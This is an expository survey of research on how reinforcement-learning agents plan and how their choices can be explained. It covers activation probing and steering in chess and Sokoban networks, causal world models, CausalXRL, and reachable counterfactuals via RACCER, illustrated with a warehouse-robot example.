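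One attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often seemed to carry information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

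The choice of puzzles limits what can be concluded from these findings. Leela had solved all of them, and in 83% the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

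### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent given no model of the game. Its network runs three layers three times per move, and its memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board.

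The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe that received the contents of the same square on the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation.

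These arrows might still play no part in how the agent chooses its moves. The probes could be picking up activations that merely correlate with its future path, in which case editing the arrows would not redirect the agent.

To test this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size in the same places. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

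| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, though their success varied widely between sets of random weights. Just disturbing the activations on the short route can evidently drive the agent off it. But the probe weights did better in all six comparisons, and they made the agent carry out a worse plan than it would otherwise have chosen.

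### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, were able to read the plan of another agent of the same design without a probe. Of the 96 channels in its memory, 59 carry the plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

The plan seems to be stored mainly in the memory's path channels. Erasing the stored contents of all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Group size doesn't explain the gap, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

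Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing with probe weights. For box movements, direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and probe edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that some of the probes' weight was on channels that only correlate with the plan.

From the network's weights, they worked out how it builds a plan:

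1. It activates path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A path that runs into a wall receives negative activations, which spread back along it and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the third step by making the negative activations positive, which should stop the erasing. This worked in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant parts of the plan, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold the next few moves. They tested the fourth step by removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both plans then stayed active.

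Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the agent favours the plan that connects to the target first, which is normally the shortest because plans grow one square at a time. They gave the agent's memory two half-built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the 13-square route, whereas an agent that compared lengths would have taken the 7-square one. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter route. The explanation "it went left because that way was shorter" would therefore misstate the cause of the agent's choice, even when the left route was shorter.

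### Right answers that the agent does not act on

An agent can also compute a good answer and then do something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. When they repeated the earlier patching, ablation and probing experiments on these puzzles, the future moves were still present and still influenced the output, which suggests that the errors were not due to a failure of look-ahead.

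The chess network's late layers increasingly favour safe moves, while the solutions often involve a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger effect than random vectors had. This supports the view that a preference for safety overrides the solution. However, the same edit also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than remove an override. It may make the network more aggressive, which suits chess puzzles.

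*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains a single decision by a newer Leela network. The network could checkmate at once with its queen, but it gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers split the network's computation into separate features, removed each one in turn and recorded how the probabilities changed. They traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defending around one pawn.

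A probe can identify the best action from a language model agent's activations far more often than the agent chooses it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents navigating a 5 × 5 grid. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe identified the best move in about 98% of states, while the agent chose it in about 41%. The researchers had trained the probe to find the best move, so its success doesn't prove that the model ever ranked the moves. Steering along the probe's weights had limited and inconsistent effects. Steering along a direction learned from how activations change when action values change worked more reliably.

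Robots that follow written instructions may have a similar fault. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could decode the link between instruction and scene over 99% of the time, and places the problem later, in the pathway that produces the action. Interventions can act on that pathway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions associated with meanings such as speed and used them to change the behaviour of a simulated and a physical robot.

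### Small networks and much labour

The clearest of these results come from board-like games for practical reasons. The networks preserve the board's layout, so researchers can tell which square a high activation concerns. The right move is often known, and a wrong theory soon leads to a false prediction.

The networks are also small enough for people to inspect by eye. Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 memory channels by hand and could not label 21 of them. Mini and colleagues found their 11 cheese channels by looking through 128. Jenner and colleagues also used inspection to identify 78 of Leela's 360 attention heads as following the moves of particular pieces. Their experiments needed comparatively little computing, about a day in total on one fast processor.

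Larger networks take more computation to patch, and their individual activations are harder to interpret. Patching needs a separate run for every place tested, which is already 960 runs per position for Leela's 15 layers and 64 squares. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a few active features at a time, can separate these quantities. Someone must then interpret the features and steer with them to test whether the policy uses them.

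Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic labelling method to find the same kinds of channels and connections in four more agents of the same design. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the Sokoban probes for the agent's own moves to networks with different numbers of layers.

AI systems can now do part of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) asked a team of six AI agents whether a trained Sokoban player plans, without giving them the findings of Bush and colleagues. Over three attempts, the team rediscovered an average of 75.8% of those findings. It was better at finding what the player's network represents than at changing the player's behaviour through interventions, and it missed that the player plans both forward and backward.

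## Does the causal model describe the task or the agent?

Interventions on activations change the agent's own network, so their results are about that agent. Many causal explanations instead come from a model of the agent's environment, which covers facts such as what a supply depot makes possible or what harm a collision does. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can explain why an agent chose an action, or only why the action was a good choice.

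### The robot that tosses a coin

Suppose a second robot works in the warehouse. The trained robot goes Long exactly when the worker is in the short corridor. The second robot tosses a coin at the junction and goes Long on heads. One morning the worker is in the short corridor, and both robots go Long. A program with a causal model of the warehouse explains both trips by the fact that going Long avoids a collision. This explanation may be true of the trained robot, but it is false of the coin-toss robot, which would have gone Long on heads even if the corridor had been empty.

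The full argument has five steps:

1. A causal model of the warehouse contains equations for what each route leads to, namely steps, collisions and reward.
2. These equations hold for any robot, because the length of a corridor and the position of the worker don't depend on how the robot chose its route.
3. To explain a trip, the program uses only these equations, the state at the junction and the route taken. All of them are the same for both robots.
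4. The program therefore gives both robots the same explanation.
5. The explanation is false of the coin-toss robot. If it is true of the trained robot, something outside the model must make it true.

The two robots differ only in the equation for the route. Action influence models leave that equation out, so Madumal and colleagues later added a surrogate tree.

### The reply that competent agents track the task

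Defenders of task models can answer that training makes the explanation true. During training, the robot lost reward when it went Short past the worker, and the algorithm adjusted its network until the robot stopped doing so. If Long had not avoided collisions, training would have produced a different policy. The facts about the warehouse therefore helped cause the policy, and so the choice. The coin-toss robot has no such history. On this view, a causal model of the task explains a choice as long as there is separate evidence that the agent is good at the task.

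Richens and Everitt (2024) support this reply mathematically in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that if an agent still chooses well after many different changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of that environment. To reconstruct the model, they mix interventions in varying proportions and find the mixture at which the agent switches actions.

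Suppose the robot at the junction can't see the corridor, but we tell it that the worker is there with probability p. If the chance of hitting a worker who is there is c, Short is worth 8 − 20cp and Long is worth 4. The two are equal when cp = 0.2. A robot that switches to Long at p = 0.4 is acting as if c were 0.5, and one that switches at p = 0.8 is acting as if c were 0.25. Similar tests on other variables reveal the rest of the model. The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent in almost all tasks. For an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

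Richens and Everitt also describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. The coin-toss robot would not, so by this standard it isn't an agent.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the reward by changing the environment, such as classifying an image. That excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, where each action affects the next state. The theorem also requires the agent to choose well across a very wide range of changes to the environment, so it doesn't apply to a robot that performs well only in the warehouse where it learned.

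### When the reply fails

A poorly trained agent may act on false expectations. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) compared two agents that play blackjack, in which a player who goes over 21 loses. One was well trained, and the other had learned from a small, fixed set of stored games. The second agent's estimates gave too much weight to going over 21 after taking another card, so it stopped too early. A causal model of the game would not reveal this error, because the rules are the same for both agents.

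To find such errors, Yau and colleagues record what the agent's action values sum over. While the agent learns, they update a table called a belief map alongside the action values:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state s′. H therefore counts the expected future visits to every state and action, with later visits discounted. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a). For the warehouse robot, a map with an entry for collisions would divide the −2 for Short into one delivery, two steps and half a collision. If the worker moved to a safer spot after training, the map would still contain half a collision, which is the expectation the robot's choice is based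 on. The match may not be exact when neural networks replace the tables.

Yau and colleagues also prove that these expectations can't be recovered after training from action values alone. In their example, two paths from the starting state both lead to a reward of 2, so the value of the starting state is 2 whichever path the agent takes. The proof doesn't rule out finding the expected path in a network's activations, as researchers did with the Sokoban agents.

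An agent can also perform a task well without having the right goal. The maze-solving mouse did well in training although it had partly learned to head for the corner rather than the cheese. Explanations based on a model of the task would attribute every step to the cheese. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem in which agents without a causal model of their environment learn spurious correlations.

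The reply also fails when the task changes after training. When the worker moved into an alcove, for example, the robot still went Long because its value for Short was out of date.

In all these cases, the explanation needs the model the agent acts on, even if that model is wrong. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies this to intention. Under its definition, which is similar to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, what an agent intended depends on the agent's subjective causal model, not the true one.

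### Discovering the links from data

Researchers can have a program find the causal graph instead of drawing it by hand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) start with records of an agent's steps. Each record contains the state variables, the action, the next state and any other outcomes, such as a crash. They assume that the variables at the next step do not affect one another directly, so every link runs from the current step to the next. The order of the steps therefore determines the direction of each link, which regression can't do.

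For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the present variable still helps predict the next one when all the other present variables are held fixed. If so, the program adds a link. Holding the others fixed matters because the policy creates correlations. In a StarCraft II task, for instance, the agent built more supply depots as the game went on. When Yu and colleagues skipped the tests, their network treated game time as the main cause of the number of depots, so the explanation would have been that there were 4 depots because the game time was 140.

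The tests would fail at the warehouse junction. The light is on exactly when the worker is there, so once the light is fixed, the worker's presence adds no information about collisions. Once the worker's presence is fixed, the light adds none either. The program would conclude that neither affects collisions. Yu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming "causal faithfulness", which means that variables are independent only where the graph makes them so. (The term has nothing to do with whether an explanation is faithful to the agent.)

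They also assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant. Suppose rush hours bring both more parcels and more workers, but the state doesn't record whether it is rush hour. The number of parcels now would help predict the number of workers at the next step, so the program would add a false link between the two.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the links are the same whatever policy collected the data. This result is useful for learning about the environment. It also formalizes step 2 of the coin-toss argument, because it means the graph contains nothing specific to the agent.

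### From links to causal chains

The discovered graph shows every link that can be active under some action. To find out which ones matter under a particular action, Yu and colleagues train a network for each variable that gives its causes different weights depending on the action:

weight of cause i = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kⱼ · q))

The list q comes from the action, and each state variable has its own learned list k. The sum runs over all the state variables that are causes, and the action gets the remaining weight. A link counts as active if its weight is above a chosen threshold, which turns the graph into an action influence model. Because the action is represented by numbers, the method also works for continuous actions such as a spacecraft's throttle.

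The researchers tested the method in an artificial environment with four actions, five state variables and many misleading correlations. It recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies. Running the independence tests separately for each action recovered 97.0%, and using the weights without any tests recovered 90.0%. These figures measure how well the model matches the environment, so they don't show how well the explanations match the agent's reasons.

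To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps using the model and the agent's policy, then traces every path of active links from the present state to the rewards. In one StarCraft example, the agent increased its supply depots from 7 to 11. This allowed it to expand from 1 barracks to 6 over the following steps, and it then trained 6 marines, each worth a reward of 1.

The policy does affect such a chain, because it determines the later actions. An agent that never trained marines would get a different chain for building the same depots. But the program takes the action it is explaining as given, so at the junction, where the robot makes only one choice, the coin-toss robot and the trained robot would get the same chain.

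### A model that the agent learns from

In the StarCraft task, the program also used the same causal model to train the agent. It repeatedly collected real steps, updated the graph and its equations, simulated further steps with them, and improved the policy on the simulated steps. Agents trained this way did almost as well as those trained with a conventional model, in which everything can affect everything else. Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful to the agent's intention when they come from the model used to train it.

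The causal model partly describes the agent, because the agent inherits the model's mistakes. The graph had no link from the number of workers to the next amount of money, although workers gather the minerals that provide income. The researchers think the agent had not explored building workers enough to reveal the link. A policy trained on simulations without that link would not learn to build workers for income, so the faulty model helps explain its behaviour better than a correct one would.

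However, the policy is a separate network that may have learned only part of what the causal model contains, and it doesn't use that model to choose actions. The model would be more closely connected to the decisions of an agent that used it to simulate each option just before choosing.

Missing links also need careful interpretation. In a lunar landing task, the researchers fitted the model to an already trained agent, and the program found no cause of the spacecraft coming to rest. They concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the policy. But the missing link shows only that the data contained too little evidence of what leads to rest, and an agent can value an outcome it rarely reaches.

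### CausalXRL and the agent's habits

CausalXRL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for games with many units, estimates the size of each effect instead of testing for independence. Experts first choose understandable features, such as the number of barracks on each side. For every ordered pair of features, the program fits a large set of small regression trees that predict the change in one feature from the current values of the others. It then computes

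effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

where f is the prediction, x contains the other features, and the cause rises from its average value (0) to one standard deviation above it (1). The program adds a link if the middle 95% of the estimates lie entirely on one side of zero. With 14 features, this took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods based on independence tests.

The data come from games the trained agent played, so the graph reflects both the rules of the game and the habits of the players. A link from the agent's barracks to its "light" units exists partly because barracks can produce them and partly because this agent uses its barracks that way. If the agent produced only "ranged" units, the link would presumably disappear.

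In some tests, Zhang and colleagues also included the agent's action as a variable. A link from a state feature to the action describes the agent's policy, which a model of the environment alone cannot do. They used these links to predict the agent's actions and compared the results with those of a decision tree.

| Task | CausalXRL | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| LunarLander | 88.7% | 85.1% |
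| PongDuel | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 86.0% | 80.3% |

The test excluded every situation where the graph contained no cause of the action, so the percentages don't measure how well CausalXRL would predict all of an agent's choices.

Zhang and colleagues tell general readers that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions". In the paper, they more cautiously describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

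They also tried the explanations on eight experienced strategy game players. All eight correctly answered a question about upcoming play when they had the causal graph, but only four did when they had earlier game states and feature importance scores instead. The sample is tiny. Also, one of the questions was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more "heavy" units, and a player could probably read the answer from the graph's arrows without understanding the agent.

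The effect estimates assume conditional ignorability, meaning that two features have no hidden common cause once the other features are fixed. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the chosen features include all the relevant state variables. That is doubtful for the strategy game, because the features count units but omit their locations. Enemy soldiers close to the base might both kill workers and prompt the agent to build defenders, and the program could then report that losing workers causes the agent to build more defenders. The researchers did include the game time, to avoid linking things that merely happen at the same stage of a game.

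Bareinboim and colleagues show that the problem is general. They construct two causal models of a Markov decision process that respond differently to interventions but produce identical observed data, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

Some links also depend on how strict the program is. When Zhang and colleagues required 99% of the estimates, instead of 95%, to be on one side of zero, three links disappeared. Two of them were the links, one in each direction, between the agent's heavy and ranged units, which the researchers had interpreted elsewhere as a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

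### A model of a mobile network

In *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) apply a task model to an agent that controls a simulated wireless network. They learn a structural causal model of how the network changes and how it generates reward, then use interventions and counterfactuals to trace the long-term effects of the agent's actions. They report that the model closely matches the simulator.

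One of their example questions is why a certain action leads to higher reward. A model of the network is the right tool for answering that, and the answer may be all an engineer needs. But the answer would be the same if the agent had picked the action at random. Explaining the agent's decision would also require evidence that the agent responds to the action's effects.

Researchers can also avoid hidden common causes more easily in a simulator, because they can record anything the program computes. In a real network, a concert might increase both demand and interference, and a model that omitted the concert could wrongly show one as causing the other.

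### Random shifts and a two-variable summary

Kekić and colleagues don't try to draw a graph of the task. Instead, they summarise how random shifts to a trained policy's actions affect its reward, using a model with only two variables:

Y = αZ + noise

Y is the total reward, and α is the strength of the effect. A learned function τ computes a single number, Z, from all the states and actions in an episode. A second function, ω, converts the shifts into a change in Z.

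The researchers can then find the effect of a set of shifts in two ways. They can run the shifted episodes and compute Z and Y from the results, or they can use ω to change Z in the small model and compute the resulting Y. Training adjusts both functions until the two methods agree as closely as possible. For each robot task, the researchers used 100,000 sets of shifts and ran 100 episodes per set. They kept the shifts just small enough not to disrupt the policy's normal behaviour.

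To make Z understandable, they build it from separate contributions for each variable at each time step. The resulting heat maps show, for example, which joint angles raise or lower the predicted reward at the moment a robot hits a ball.

Many different summaries could in principle fit the data, and then none of them would be *the* explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, if four conditions hold:

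- Noise enters the system by simple addition, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in the states and actions has a suitable distribution, such as a normal one. (Its Fourier transform must never be zero.)
- Z has some effect on the reward.
- The summary matches the full system for every possible shift of every state and action variable.

The proof does not guarantee that an exact summary exists. The method found the exact summary in tests on ten artificial systems designed to have one. The robot experiments don't meet the last condition, because the researchers shifted only the actions and used a finite number of shifts. They suspect that infinitely many summaries may fit when the shifts leave gaps. The heat maps are therefore useful hypotheses about a policy, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are the only ones that fit the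 data.

The method handles hidden common causes better than the others do because the experimenters generate the shifts at random, so nothing hidden can influence both the shifts and the reward. This doesn't help with variables that the shifts can't change, such as the path of an incoming ball. The first condition also requires that no hidden factor affects both the states and the noise in the rewards.

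### What the shifts revealed

In the first task, a policy had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there with a weak motor. Kekić and colleagues examined two policies:

- Policy A earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so the difference must come from the policy.
- Policy B would have earned more with its torque shifted in the negative direction. Recordings showed that it often let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it through a full circle to recover.

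The second task simulated a robot arm playing table tennis. Reward was high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. The robot also had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net, which was consistent with the positions of 400 missed balls.

These findings would help an engineer improve the policies, but they explain why the reward varied, not why the policy chose its actions. Policy A's heat maps show that it does worse when swinging anticlockwise, but not what in its network makes it push differently on that side. Some of the causes, such as where the ball bounces, aren't the robot's choices. A full explanation of why the arm swung too early would have to identify what the policy was responding to.

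### Changing the policy while the task stays fixed

An experiment can settle whether an explanation depends on the agent. Keep the task exactly as it is, replace the policy, and generate the explanation again for the same action in the same state. If the explanation never changes, it describes the task. Replacing the trained warehouse robot with the coin-toss robot should have these results:

| Source of the explanation | Result for the coin-toss robot |
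|---|---|
| Model of the warehouse alone | The same explanation |
| Yu and colleagues' causal chain | The same explanation, since no further choices follow |
| CausalXRL with the route as a variable | No link from the worker or the light to the route |
| Kekić and colleagues' summary | A different one, since going Short past the worker now causes the largest losses |

The comparisons between the two blackjack agents and between the two pendulum policies come close to this experiment. In each comparison, the task was the same but the explanations differed, so belief maps and two-variable summaries depend on the agent.

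A changed explanation doesn't by itself show that the method has found the reason for a choice. The summary for the coin-toss robot changes because that robot loses reward in a different way, but the new summary would still not mention the coin. A stricter version of the test would require the explanation to change from "the worker was in the corridor" to "the coin landed heads".

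## Must a counterfactual state be one that could occur?

To learn what a policy responds to, a researcher has to run it in states other than the actual one. Researchers disagree about which states they may use, partly because they merge four separate demands:

- Realism: a person would take the image for a real frame.
- Plausibility: the state obeys the rules of the environment.
- Reachability: the environment can get from the actual state to this one, ideally in a few actions.
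- Validity: the agent really does choose the other action there.

A state can meet some of these demands and fail others. An adversarial image looks real and changes the agent's action, but it shows no new situation. A record of a bike station with 40 bikes and 30 docks breaks the rules, although a list of numbers can't look unreal. In chess, a position with one extra bishop may be legal, but no sequence of moves brings a captured bishop back. Jasmina Gajcin gives a similar chess example in AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview about her research. Her counterfactual position closely resembles the actual one, but the players can't reach it from the present game.

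### The case for reachable states

Gajcin begins with explanations of loan decisions. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan can try to earn more. If the suggested change is impossible, or the bank changes its conditions in the meantime, the applicant wastes effort and may stop trusting the system.

Measures such as proximity and sparsity don't protect against this in reinforcement learning, because they compare only features. Two states may differ in one feature and lie many actions apart. Others may look very different although a single action connects them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions A that leads from the actual state s to a state where the agent chooses the desired action a′. They score each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

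R = the number of actions in A
F = 1 − the probability that the agent would take all the actions in A
S = 1 − the probability that the agent chooses a′ after A

R measures reachability. F measures what they call fidelity, which is how likely the agent would be to take the path. This differs from an explanation being faithful to what produced the choice. They convert action values to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(Q) for one action by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. At the junction with the worker present, Long has a value of 4 and Short has a value of −2, so Long gets a probability of 0.998. S measures the risk that chance events spoil the result. They minimise the weighted sum αR + βF + γS.

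Suppose the robot can also wait at the junction, and the worker leaves during each step of waiting with probability 0.5 and doesn't come back. S is 0.5 after one wait and about 0.06 after four. We divide R by a limit of 20 actions to put it on the same scale. R + S then falls from 0.55 for one wait to 0.26 for four, and rises to 0.28 for five. So the best explanation on these two measures is that the robot would go Short if it waited four steps. But if the robot strongly prefers going Long to waiting, F is close to 1 for every such path, and the explanation describes something this robot would hardly ever do.

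### The tree search

RACCER finds the sequence with a tree search that needs a simulator but no access to the agent's network:

1. Start the tree with the actual state.
2. Walk down from there to a state with no branches yet. At each step, take the action with the best average score so far plus a bonus for actions the search has seldom tried.
3. Try every available action from that state and add the resulting states to the tree. Where chance is involved, sample several results.
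4. Replay the path to each new state 10 times to estimate S, then score the state and update the averages along the path.
5. After 300 rounds, discard every state in which the agent doesn't choose a′ and return the best of the rest.

Gajcin and Dusparic used two small tasks to compare this method with GANterfactual-RL, which generates a state directly. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, the agent must line up with a dragon and shoot it, but the trees and walls that block the way can grow back. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid where a move from an icy square may fail.

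| Measure | Gridworld, GANterfactual-RL | Gridworld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Answers that obey the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid answers | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| R, scaled to 0–1 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| S | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

RACCER's scores are perfect by design, since it visits only states the simulator produces and discards the invalid ones. The fairer comparison is the share of all questions that got a valid answer, which was 75% against 58% in the gridworld and 81% against 46% in Frozen Lake. The gap in R is also partly due to scoring, because the researchers gave a generated state the worst value, 1, when they couldn't find it in a tree of limited depth.

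RACCER left 123 of 500 gridworld questions unanswered. In 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never choose the action the question asked about, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. In the other 43, or 8.6% of all questions, an answer existed but the search failed to find it. In Frozen Lake, this happened for only 5 of 400 questions, or 1.25%. With a poorly trained Frozen Lake agent, RACCER answered only 43.5% of questions, though only 20% of GANterfactual-RL's answers were valid.

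### Do people learn more from reachable states?

Gajcin and Dusparic also showed people gridworld explanations and asked them to predict the agent's actions in new states. The 63 people who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76.2% of the time, and the 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's were right 70.9% of the time (p = 0.0185). The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either kind helped.

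The result doesn't show that reachability made the difference, either. RACCER's states were also always valid, meaning that the agent takes the promised action in them. Many of GANterfactual-RL's states were invalid, which could easily mislead someone who has to predict actions. The researchers had filtered the material for realistic states, so we can learn little from the result about states that break the rules.

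The other results were mixed. Given a stated preference, participants had to choose between an agent that avoids costs and one that finishes quickly. They chose correctly 53.2% of the time with RACCER's explanations and 58.6% with GANterfactual-RL's. They rated RACCER's explanations more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more actionable (p = 0.073), although the main argument for requiring reachable states is that they give usable advice.

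Some evidence from outside reinforcement learning counts against putting plausibility first. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that people doing an abstract task learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

### Looking forward and looking back

Gajcin and colleagues later released EARL, a software library with two faster versions of RACCER. Both replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of action sequences and selects the best.

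RACCER-Advance starts from the present and searches for future actions that would lead to a different decision, which is what somebody who can still direct the robot needs. It might find that the robot would go Short after waiting four steps. For somebody investigating yesterday's trip, RACCER-Rewind starts several steps in the past and searches for different actions that would have led to a different decision. It might find that the robot would have gone Short if it had stopped to charge its battery before setting out, because the worker would have left by the time the robot reached the junction.

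The researchers compared four methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. A state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They chose 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value, and each method found an explanation for 99% of them.

| Method | Plausible states | Pre-training | Time per explanation | Features changed, out of 38 |
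|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | About 14 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 26 |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | None | 191 seconds | 12 |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | None | 35 seconds | 22 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | None | 71 seconds | 23 |

A state counted as plausible if no station held or lent more bikes than its capacity and every shortage was below capacity. A generator can produce states that violate these limits because it doesn't follow the system's causal structure, whereas a simulator can't produce such states.

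Pre-training GANterfactual-RL takes as long as generating about 1,400 explanations with RACCER-Advance. A company that explains every decision would therefore save time with GANterfactual-RL, provided it checks the states and discards the implausible ones. An engineer with 20 puzzling decisions would do better with RACCER. Neither method suits a user who wants a reachable explanation within a second or two.

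Requiring reachable states has a drawback that doesn't depend on computing speed, as the last column shows. When time passes in a bike-sharing system, customers come and go at every station, so even the tree search returned states with about 12 changed features. Such a state shows that the agent would have acted differently, but not which change was responsible. The agent also has roughly 250 possible actions, and the researchers accepted any change of action, so moving six bikes instead of five would count. They did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

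### Two robots that only impossible states can tell apart

Even an unlimited search of the states that can occur may fail to find the reason for a choice. Suppose the warehouse has two robots, each with a sensor for the worker and a camera that sees the warning light. The sensor robot goes Long when its sensor detects the worker, and the light robot goes Long when the light is on.

| Worker | Light | Can it occur? | Sensor robot | Light robot |
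|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | Yes | Long | Long |
| Absent | Off | Yes | Short | Short |
| Absent | On | No | Short | Long |
| Present | Off | No | Long | Short |

The two robots act differently only in the impossible states, so a method that uses only plausible states will explain both with the same counterfactual, an empty corridor with the light off.

The difference matters because some states are impossible only while the warehouse works as it should. If the bulb burns out while the worker is in the corridor, the light robot goes Short and may hit him. A method that rules out the state "worker present, light off" can't reveal this danger. Elashkin and Grumberg accept unreachable states in STACHE, their exact search of nearby states, to probe the policy's logic in situations it wouldn't normally meet.

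Real agents make the same mistake as the light robot. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe agents that estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Their software, HackAtari, edits the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. This should not make the game harder, but agents that rely on the paddle play worse.

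Gajcin and Dusparic themselves look for strange states when they want to find faults. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) sets one feature at a time to a new value and keeps only the changes that lead to highly novel states. Novelty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has met the state, or 1 if it never has. With their threshold of 0.9, only states the agent had met at most once qualify.

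One of their test agents drives behind another car towards a traffic light. The researchers scrambled the light's colour during training, so the agent learned to copy the car ahead, which worked as long as that car obeyed the light. When they set the light to red but let the car ahead keep driving, the agent ran the light.

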